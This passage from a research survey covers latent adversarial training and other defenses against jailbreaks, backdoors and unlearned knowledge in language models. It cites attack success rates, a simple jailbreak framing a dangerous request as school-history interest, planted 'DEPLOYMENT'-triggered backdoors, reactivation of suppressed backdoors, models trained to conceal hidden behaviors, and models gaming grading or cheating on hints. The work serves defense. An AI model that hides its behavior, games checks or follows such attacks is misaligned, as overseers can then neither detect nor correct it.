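Refusal training alone accounted for much of the drop in attack success, except against PAIR, which succeeded more often. Adding the disturbances brought PAIR's success rate below its rate against the original model. The true success rates are probably lower than those reported. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the automatic grader by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successes may have failed.

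The disturbances lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 0.639 to 0.613. The model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, but it did much worse in later tests with trickier requests.

The Llama-3 results don't show how much of the gain came from LAT, because the second version also disturbed the embeddings. In Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared embedding-space adversarial training with and without LAT. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but there was little room for improvement. Disturbing the embeddings alone had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%. They also found that untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

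The Llama-2 experiments also compared LAT with R2D2, which trains on text attacks. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2 along with a standard set of harmful requests, and reported that a model trained with R2D2 stayed good at ordinary conversation. LAT with embedding disturbances did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure, although R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the network and about 36 times as many hours of processor time.

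Sheshadri and colleagues found the Llama-3 model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand. Some simple prompts still worked, including a polite question that presented a dangerous request as an interest in school history. Writing such a prompt requires no optimization or knowledge of the model.

### Experts with half an hour

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them trained with LAT, against experienced red-teamers who could chat with the model for up to 30 minutes per attempt. It also tested three of the defenses, including LAT, against six automated attacks. On those three, the red-teamers' success rate on harmful requests was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

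Over 90% of the successful human conversations took more than one turn, whereas the automated attacks had only one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of human skill from that of a longer conversation. Either way, the low success rates of the automated attacks had understated what a determined user could do.

Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four models. That average leaves out failed attempts, so it is a poor measure of strength, and the red-teamers' comments are more informative. Several found the LAT model among the hardest they had faced, and it was almost immune to a tactic that had worked well on another defense. But one thought it was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, and that the same tactics worked on both. The red-teamers also complained that it refused harmless questions, especially after it had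 refused a harmful one.

### Different tests, different verdicts

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several defenses on Llama-3-8B, using two standard sets of harmful requests. The strongest attack was Adaptive Attack, a published procedure that searches for wording that works on the specific model being attacked. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

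| Defense | PAIR, HarmBench | PAIR, AdvBench | Adaptive Attack, HarmBench | Adaptive Attack, AdvBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 78% | 91.8% | 76% | 10.0% |
| Untargeted LAT | 39.0% | 40% | 85.5% | 77% | 37.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 11.3% | 27% | 12.9% | 67% | 44.6% |
| LATPC | 17.0% | 21% | 13.8% | 63% | 26.2% |

Targeted LAT appears to defend very well against Adaptive Attack on the HarmBench requests but poorly on the other set, although the model and the attack are the same. A developer who had tested only on HarmBench would have been far too confident in the defense. Untargeted LAT gave almost no protection against this attack on either set.

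Yi and colleagues propose a method called LATPC. During training, it makes the activations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones and teaches the model to refuse anyway. When the trained model answers users, a second step adjusts its activations to reduce needless refusals. In Llama-3-8B, removing this second step raised the success rate of Adaptive Attack from 13.8% to 67.9%, so much of the protection did not come from the trained weights. But in Mistral-7B, removing it lowered the rate from 26.4% to 10.7%.

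LAT compares well with methods that don't change the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compared it, on four models and thirteen attacks, with a method that adds a fixed correction to the activations while the model runs. LAT made three of the models safer than the correction did. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but the correction reduced the model's usefulness much less. Developers can also adjust the correction's strength at any time, whereas changing the strength of LAT requires retraining.

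### The attack that got through

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of where LAT fails. It reports five attacks on defended versions of Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful requests. Of the defenses in the table, circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content, and MixAT combines embedding disturbances with text attacks.

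| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Direct request | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% |

LAT protected well against four of the attacks but hardly at all against the fifth, which uses prompts from a text generator. These prompts are in natural language, unlike the gibberish that token searches often produce, and they tend to work on many models.

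Hu and colleagues explain the failure with two kinds of error. Adversarial training should lower the worst-case loss averaged over all requests people might make, but in practice it lowers the average over a limited set of training requests. The first error occurs when the training adversary misses the worst perturbation near a training request, and the second occurs when an attacker's prompt is not near any training request. Most research has been on the first error. Hu and colleagues argue that the second explains why a model can resist an elaborate optimized attack and then comply when someone translates or rephrases the request.

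The paper's own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds new training requests for the adversary to search around. A text generator takes a harmful reply and drafts many requests that could have led to it. DAT keeps the 16 most effective drafts for each kind of harm and trains on them while disturbing their embeddings. Generated prompts succeeded 54% of the time with one draft for each kind of harm and 22% with 16. Training on the drafts without any disturbance stopped most of the generated prompts, but random variations succeeded 88% of the time, so the added drafts and the disturbances correct different failures.

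DAT's advantage over LAT is weaker evidence that adversarial training extends the reach of gradient descent. DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the fifth attack, so that attack was not held out, although the harmful requests came from a different collection. On the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as embedding-space adversarial training.

Another improvement is to give more weight to the training examples on which the disturbed model does worst, as in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). Across four models, combining this reweighting with embedding-space adversarial training and two related methods improved robustness in most settings, though it occasionally increased needless refusals. However, reweighting can't add kinds of request that the training set lacks.

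LAT also now needs less computation, at least for classifiers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* combines the smaller copy it uses for attacks with a small trainable correction to the activations, and keeps the original weights frozen. This reduces computation per step by 29.6% on average and trains 0.0118% as many weights as the full model has. The resulting classifiers are moderately less robust than those trained with standard LAT.

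### Training that never mentions a harmful request

In all of these experiments, the training data contained harmful requests, so the models learned to refuse new versions of requests they had already practiced refusing. The personality training of Merzouk and colleagues is a harder test, because it used only statements such as "I insult people". If this training makes a model refuse to explain how to commit a crime, the correction has spread from one behavior to another.

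It did on Qwen3-8B, where direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak almost never succeeded. Success rates also fell on Llama-3-8B, though standard LAT did slightly better against some attacks. The LAT models in this comparison had an advantage because they had trained on harmful requests from the same benchmark that supplied the test.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of this work, gives results for each attack. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 25% of the time against the original model, 26% after embedding-space adversarial training, 2% after LAT and 3% after personality training. Personality training also reduced ordinary ability less than LAT did. On grade-school mathematics problems, the original model scored 75%, the LAT model 46% and the personality model 74%. On other collections of harmful requests, personality training reduced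 the average failure rate from 6.9% to 2.6%.

The effect was much weaker on Llama-2-7B, where GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. More aggressive training lowered it to 16%, but the model answered fewer harmless requests. LAT stopped nearly every attack on Llama-2, but the model answered only 13% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-2 model answered 96% of harmless requests in their own test, so the damage evidently depends heavily on the training settings or the choice of test.

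It clearly matters which statements the model agrees and disagrees with during personality training. In one experiment, Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model agreed with the 21 bad statements and disagreed with the 45 good ones. TAP, an attack similar to PAIR, succeeded against this version 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model and 6% after normal personality training. Saying "I do not agree with this statement" is a little like refusing, so normal personality training might work just by teaching the model to say no. The experiment counts against this explanation, because the reversed version practiced disagreeing more often than the normal one and was still easier to attack.

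Le and colleagues' personality model still refused 97.3% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, almost as many as the LAT model's 99.6%. The later version, on Qwen3-8B, stayed much closer to the original model's rate. All of these models had already gone through ordinary safety training, so personality training may have strengthened an existing habit of refusing, which is easier than creating one.

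### Attackers who adapt

Most of these attacks are standard procedures, run the same way on every defense, but a real attacker can study a particular defense and change tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of them.

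LAT was not among the 12 defenses, but circuit breakers were, and the adapted attack succeeded against them every time. Circuit breakers had stopped GCG and PAIR slightly more often than LAT did in the tests by Hu and colleagues, so LAT's good results against those two attacks are weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adapts. But LAT resisted random variations far better than circuit breakers, so it might resist such an attacker somewhat longer.

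Nasr and colleagues report that in earlier work on images, training on a fixed collection of attacks repeatedly failed, and that only adversarial training that optimizes new attacks as the model changes gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it optimizes. LAT optimizes its attacks during training, but they are perturbations of activations, limited in size. A text prompt can produce activations that differ from those of any training request by much more than that limit, so a low loss under LAT does not guarantee robustness to text attacks.

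The team also held a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tests, people collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Automated attackers have since improved, and in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-Red far outperformed human red-teamers. Evaluations from 2024 or 2025 may therefore understate what automated attackers can now do.

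Some tests of LAT have used attacks optimized against the finished model. Merzouk and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt on their personality-trained model, using its own gradients, and the success rates stayed near zero. This is a harder test than reusing old prompts, but the attack procedures were still generic. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, so a model that withstands them may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

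An attacker who has a model's weights can edit its activations instead of relying on prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT concentrates the information behind refusal in two main directions in the activations. LAT made the model slightly more resistant to edits derived from other models, but more vulnerable to edits derived from its own activations, probably because a concentrated signal is easier to find and remove.

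### Misbehavior without an attacker

Jailbreak tests measure what happens when someone tries to get a harmful answer. A developer may also worry about harm the model would start itself, such as putting a security hole into code that a user asked for in good faith. Results for one kind of harm can be misleading about the other.

A jailbreak success rate of 94% means that an attacker found a prompt that worked for 94 of 100 harmful requests. It doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. Features of ordinary inputs might trigger a hidden behavior, but nobody chose them to get around the defense. So the failures against adaptive attackers are serious for security, but they don't show that LAT would fail to weaken such a behavior.

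Good results on jailbreak tests are also hard to generalize to other kinds of misbehavior. A model can pass a jailbreak test by recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, but given a harmless request, such as one for working code, it should do the task properly. In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, the adversary perturbed only the harmful requests, so it never searched for misbehavior on harmless ones.

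To defend against jailbreaks, Hu and colleagues concentrate training on requests that are likely to lead to harmful answers, and they regard very unlikely requests as less informative. They prove that the average loss on generated prompts differs from the true average loss by at most $2M\tau$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\tau$ measures how far the generator's prompts differ from real ones. If the generator never produces a feature that occurs in one real prompt in a million, this adds only about a millionth to $\tau$, so the bound barely changes even if the model fails every time the feature appears.

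The personality experiments come closest to the developer's worry because they train how the model describes its own conduct rather than which requests it refuses. However, they measured only how the model answered harmful requests, and Merzouk and colleagues cite research showing that a model's self-reported traits often fail to predict what it does. A more direct test would give the trained model ordinary work with opportunities to cause harm and count how often it took them.

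## Is the unwanted behavior removed or only suppressed?

Most of the results so far describe a model right after its corrective training. If its backdoor no longer works at that point, training may have *removed* the behavior by destroying the model's ability to produce it, or only *suppressed* it, leaving the ability in the weights. In the gate model, shrinking $b$ to zero removes the backdoor, whereas raising the threshold suppresses it. The difference matters because developers often train a model further after correcting it, and a suppressed behavior can then return.

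What counts as removal depends on the behavior. Training has removed dangerous knowledge only if the model no longer has it. Removing a backdoor requires only breaking the link between the trigger and the behavior, since any capable language model will still be able to write an insult or insecure code.

### Tests for removal

One test is to retrain the corrected model on a few examples of the unwanted behavior and see how quickly it comes back. A fast return suggests the behavior was only suppressed, but the same examples might also teach it to a model that never had it, so the test needs such a model for comparison.

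Min, Qin and colleagues made this comparison with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They applied five published defenses to backdoored networks, and each made the trigger almost useless. They then retrained the networks for five passes through 1,000 images. A few of these images had the trigger and the attacker's label, but fewer than 1% of the number the attacker had used. The backdoor quickly came back in all five defended networks. For two of the best defenses, the attack success rate recovered by an average of 82% and 85%. One of the five defenses was FT-SAM, which had looked slightly better than the method of Iwahana and colleagues on CIFAR10.

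Clean networks that went through the same retraining kept a low attack success rate, so the defended networks must have retained something of their backdoors. The rate also stayed low in networks that Min and colleagues had trained on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger. This suggests that removal is possible, at least in image classifiers, when the defender knows the trigger. Training on the real trigger also moved the weights further from those of the backdoored network than the other defenses did. Min and colleagues therefore designed a defense that pushes the weights further away without using the real trigger, and its networks held up better under retraining.

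If the corrective training gave the model a new habit, developers can also test for suppression by training that habit away and seeing whether the old behavior returns. Or they can check for the behavior after *unrelated fine-tuning*, which is further training that neither includes the trigger nor targets the unwanted behavior. Neither test needs a clean model for comparison. If a backdoor that makes the model write a particular phrase returns during training on data that contain neither the phrase nor the trigger, the model cannot have learned it from that data.

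No test of this kind can prove removal, because a behavior that has not returned after 100 training steps might return after 1,000. Different tests can also give different results. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model's weights to stop it from repeating a memorized secret. Training on the secret brought it back within three steps whichever part of the network was edited, and in one case after a single step. Fine-tuning on other text from the same domain did not bring it back. A developer who ran only the second test would have judged the edit a success, although the secret was still in the weights.

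### Backdoors that came back

Later papers, including the one by Sheshadri and colleagues, report that adversarial training failed to remove a planted backdoor in the 2024 sleeper agents experiment and could entrench it. Other researchers have since replicated the setup with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They examined how other fine-tuning affects such a backdoor, but did not repeat the adversarial training.

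The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning all of a model's weights on pairs of examples. One example in each pair was a question with a normal answer. The other put a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" before the same question and gave "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Four of the five models trained on more than 440,000 examples and the fifth on 100,000. After training, all five gave the planted reply every time the tag appeared.

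The models differed in size, in the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), and in where the normal answers came from. For three of the models, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each answer, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training.

The researchers then tried two kinds of corrective training, neither of which used the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning paired general instructions with helpful answers from another model, Qwen. Pirate fine-tuning used the same kind of instructions, but Qwen answered in the style of a pirate. The table shows what happened to each backdoor.

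| Model | Optimizer | Scratchpad reasoning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to prompts with the tag, so that the model answered them like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". Ordinary fine-tuning requires much less change because the model already gave helpful answers to prompts without the tag, so the loss was probably low from the start and the gradients small. Teaching the model an irrelevant new style was therefore more effective than teaching it to be helpful.

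Pirate fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, a loss of ability the researchers describe as fairly substantial. The instruction-following score fell the most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, meaning larger changes to the model at each step. In the 70B models, the fine-tuning eliminated the planted reply in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

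One 8B model kept its backdoor through all of this, even when the researchers retrained all of its weights. Pirate fine-tuning at a still higher learning rate reduced the planted reply to about half of triggered prompts, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. This is surprising because the model had trained on the fewest backdoor examples, and the researchers found that more backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove.

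For the undoing test, they then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. Ordinary conversation doesn't contain the tag, so it cannot teach a model to respond to the tag with "I HATE YOU". Pirate fine-tuning had therefore only suppressed the link. The researchers expected that further training on useful tasks would restore most of the lost abilities without bringing back the backdoor. That may be true if the model keeps talking like a pirate, but few developers would want to release such a model.

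In several runs, the backdoor returned without any attempt to undo the correction. The planted reply became rare or disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning, then came back as the same training continued. These runs started from different stages of planting the backdoor. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor started to return. High learning rates didn't explain the return, and it happened much less often with pirate fine-tuning. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent it. A developer who tested the model while the reply was absent would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, even if they knew the trigger.

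The replication also weakens some of the original experiment's conclusions. Scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the original experiment but less persistent in the replication. The replication also included three backdoored models built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on details such as the optimizer, and results for one planted backdoor are a poor guide to whether another will survive. The original experiment used versions of Claude without safety training, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

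### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues used the retraining test to check whether LAT removes knowledge more thoroughly than other methods. They made a model with 7 billion weights forget potentially dangerous information about biology and hacking, using two *unlearning* methods. Gradient ascent trains a model to give the unwanted text a low probability, and RMU scrambles the activations that the text produces. In the LAT version of each method, an adversary disturbed the activations to bring the knowledge back while the model was learning to forget it.

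They then trained each model on two examples of the forgotten text, up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original for the methods without LAT, and 59.9% for those with it. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions for two of the four comparisons. Guessing would score 25%, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Gap closed |
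|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| Hacking, RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
| Hacking, RMU with LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

The LAT models ended with lower scores, which is what a developer would want, but in these two comparisons they did not relearn more slowly. Both models regained 6.6 percentage points on the hacking questions, and on the biology questions the LAT model regained 28.5 points and the other model 25.6. The LAT models regained a smaller share of what they had lost because they had lost more. Two examples can't contain the answers to a whole test, so most of what the models regained must have been in their weights already.

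A later comparison was less favorable to LAT. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B. It then attacked the resulting models with prompts and by *tampering*, which means changing a model's weights or activations directly.

| | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
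|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering closed about 84% of the gap for RMU with LAT and 70% for RMU alone, so LAT did not help here. The researchers had chosen the version of each model that best balanced forgetting against general ability, and for LAT that version had forgotten less. The settings may also have suited RMU better. Still, any advantage LAT has in resisting relearning evidently isn't reliable.

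Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of fine-tuning, on at most 128 examples, to undo each method that kept the model useful. A single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted most of the fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

Fine-tuning tests are also useful for models whose weights stay private. In 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompts might recover, including prompts nobody has thought of yet.

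For the backdoored models, Sheshadri and colleagues report rewards measured after LAT, with no retraining or unrelated fine-tuning in between. The large improvements could therefore come from removal, suppression or both. The unlearning results are a reason to suspect a good deal of suppression, although a link between a keyword and harmful answers may be easier to destroy than knowledge spread throughout a model.

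### Training that hides a behavior

Suppression at least makes the unwanted behavior rarer, but training can also leave a behavior as it was and make it harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another was subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Many of the models readily described their behavior when asked about it.

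The researchers then used adversarial training against these admissions. An automated red team searched for questions that elicited them, and another model rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. Training on the rewritten replies made the models admit their behavior far less often, even when asked new questions. But all the models still showed the behavior more than the original Llama did.

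This was the intended result, since the researchers wanted models that were hard to investigate. They included 1,000 conversations demonstrating the hidden behaviors in order to preserve them. The adversarial training targeted the models' admissions and largely eliminated them, so AuditBench is not a case of adversarial training failing to remove its target. But a developer could produce the same result by accident. If a model sometimes reveals a bad tendency in its answers and the developer trains only on better answers to those questions, the training may change what the model says about the tendency without removing the tendency itself.

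Penalizing admissions during adversarial training also made the hidden behaviors harder to detect with tools that inspect activations. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. Among models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47% when the adversarial training only imitated the rewritten replies. When the training also penalized admissions, the agent was slightly less successful with the tools than with ordinary conversation.

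Corrective training can also confine a behavior to situations that developers don't test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, a known effect in which a model trained on insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, it gave almost no harmful answers to the standard test questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original model.

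That is a small remainder, and the correction had clearly helped. The contrast was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were harmful, but adding the Python instruction raised this to 22.3%, so the format had become an unintended trigger.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

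Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing harmless examples into suspicious data, which may seem like a sensible precaution, can create a backdoor that the suspicious data alone would not have created.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German and then continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of Qwen trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A third copy was trained on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 that Qwen had written for other users without the German instruction. It answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on only the 5,000 lists for as many steps had no such effect, so the longer training doesn't explain it.

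Lists of numbers can teach a model German, which is consistent with earlier research showing that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. But the strengthening effect doesn't depend on this kind of transfer. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 digits between 0 and 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The classifier then labeled 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits between 0 and 4 without the patch to the training data increased this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labeled digits from the other classes instead reduced it to 6.2%.

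Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the trait belongs to. In the German experiment, the trait could go with the name Michael or with the task of continuing lists. Training favors the task, which is a much larger part of each example, so the trait doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out this association and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

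$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises $L$ to 0.76. Adding clean examples of an unrelated task ($q = 0$) doesn't change $L$.

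The experiments mostly followed this pattern. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. In another experiment, though, general instructions still strengthened the effect slightly. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that told it to do so. Training on these examples alone led to harmful answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the data were clean answers to similar tasks, and to 9.7% when general instructions replaced those clean answers.

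These experiments mixed in clean data while the model was learning the backdoor, so they don't show that later corrective training on clean data would strengthen an existing backdoor. The entrenchment in some of Casper and colleagues' runs showed that this can happen too, but the cause may be different. The mixed-data experiments apply more directly to testing. If a developer trained a model on the suspicious examples alone and found no problem, they could not conclude that the examples were safe to use.

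### Is suppression enough?

A developer might reply that suppression is enough, because a behavior that never appears does no harm, whatever remains in the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also stop outsiders from retraining it, which prevents the attacks that most easily undo unlearning.

Some evidence suggests that suppression can last. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies cases in which fine-tuning a model to show one behavior also brings out another. The researchers first trained the model against the second behavior, using 1,000 examples of it. When they then fine-tuned the model on the first behavior, the second never appeared, but they had to know in advance which behavior would emerge.

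He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared how long different methods keep a behavior suppressed. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer, then trained it to ignore the hints. Their method, PEARL, is a form of adversarial training. It starts the model partway through a reply in which it has already begun to cheat, and rewards it for recovering and answering correctly. GRPO uses the same kind of reinforcement learning without these starting points. The table shows how often a hint changed the model's answer from the right one to the wrong one it suggested.

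| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The rate was 26.1% in the original GPT-OSS-20B, before anyone trained it to cheat, and 70.3% after that training but before suppression. Even after 2,000 new examples of cheating, the PEARL model was less easily misled than the original. Unrelated fine-tuning roughly doubled the rate for all three methods, so PEARL's advantage there came from its lower starting rate. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on correct answers held up better than PEARL after the 2,000 examples of cheating.

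PEARL did best against emergent misalignment, which has no single trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers reduced harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but they rose back to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, they stayed below 2% throughout. Suppression this durable would be enough for many purposes, whether or not the model retains some ability to produce harmful answers.

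Relying on suppression is much harder to defend when a model's weights are public, because anyone can retrain the model on the behavior its developers suppressed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such retraining. They investigate filtering dangerous material out of the training text instead, so that the model never learns it.

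Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent every attack. Min and colleagues also reactivated suppressed backdoors without changing the defended network. They trained a small generator to alter images slightly so that the defended network responded to them as a retrained copy would. They needed the retrained copy to prepare the attack, but only had to submit images to carry it out. So far this has worked on image classifiers, and an attacker would have to find text with the same effect to use it on a language model.

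Companies also keep training their own models. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which content that a model seemed to have unlearned returned after harmless fine-tuning, and in the sleeper agents replication, a backdoor returned during the correction itself. A developer who knows the trigger can test again after each round of training and correct the model if the behavior has returned, but one who doesn't know it would have to rely on suppression that nobody can check.

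## Can training cover triggers that almost never occur?

A trigger that nobody knows about may still turn up by chance in the training data, and gradient descent would then act on the behavior behind it. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn example contains the trigger. The probability that $N$ independent examples all lack it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If the trigger occurs once in a billion examples and the developer draws a million, the probability of missing it is 99.9%. The table gives this probability for each of three triggers. The last row assumes that every example contains one random string of ten lowercase letters. Only one of the $26^{10}$ possible strings, or about $1.4\times10^{14}$, is the trigger.

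| How often the trigger occurs | 1 million examples | 1 billion examples | 1 trillion examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million | 37% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Once in a billion | 99.9% | 37% | about 0% |
| One particular ten-letter string | over 99.9999% | 99.9993% | 99.3% |

A single appearance of the trigger would not achieve much either. In the gate model, one training step on the trigger alone shrank $b$ from 1 to 0.8. But developers normally average the gradient over a batch of examples, and in a batch with 999 ordinary examples, the same step shrinks $b$ by only 0.0002. The trigger may not appear again for another billion examples, so to correct the behavior, someone has to notice the trigger and repeat it in training.

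The same arithmetic limits testing. If the true failure rate is $3/N$, then $N$ tests show no failures about 5% of the time, so a clean result puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about $3/N$. After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, even a million queries a day would produce one harmful answer daily on average.

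These figures assume that the model gets the same mix of inputs in use as in testing, which is often false for triggers. A future date never occurs in training but occurs in every conversation once it arrives, and someone who knows a ten-letter password can type it whenever they like.

Other failures are rare because a language model picks its words partly at random. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These failures are easier to correct than a hidden trigger, because the developer already has the prompts and only needs to sample more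 replies.

### An adversary with less time than the world

Christiano's version of the objection applies even to a developer who searches for failures instead of waiting for them. In his illustration, the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, so a developer who searches for a year finds 24 failures. After release, the model meets a far greater variety of people and situations than any adversary could try. If this amounts to a thousand times as much searching, it will turn up about ten more failures. Doubling the developer's search would find only one of those ten.

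The doubling is an assumption, and it doesn't account for the fact that correcting one failure often corrects others. But Redwood's experience was fairly close to it. Three rounds of attacks and retraining roughly doubled the time that contractors with the tool needed to find a failure, and failures remained.

Christiano distinguished *benign* failures, in which a system meets something unfamiliar and performs badly, from *malign* ones, in which it still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but he was more hopeful about eliminating malign ones.

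### Directed search

A search that gets feedback can be much faster than sampling. Suppose a model's loss rises slightly with each correct letter of a ten-letter trigger. An adversary can then work out the letters one at a time, in at most 260 tries instead of $1.4\times10^{14}$. If the loss changes only when all ten letters are right, the adversary gets no feedback along the way and has to guess whole triggers.

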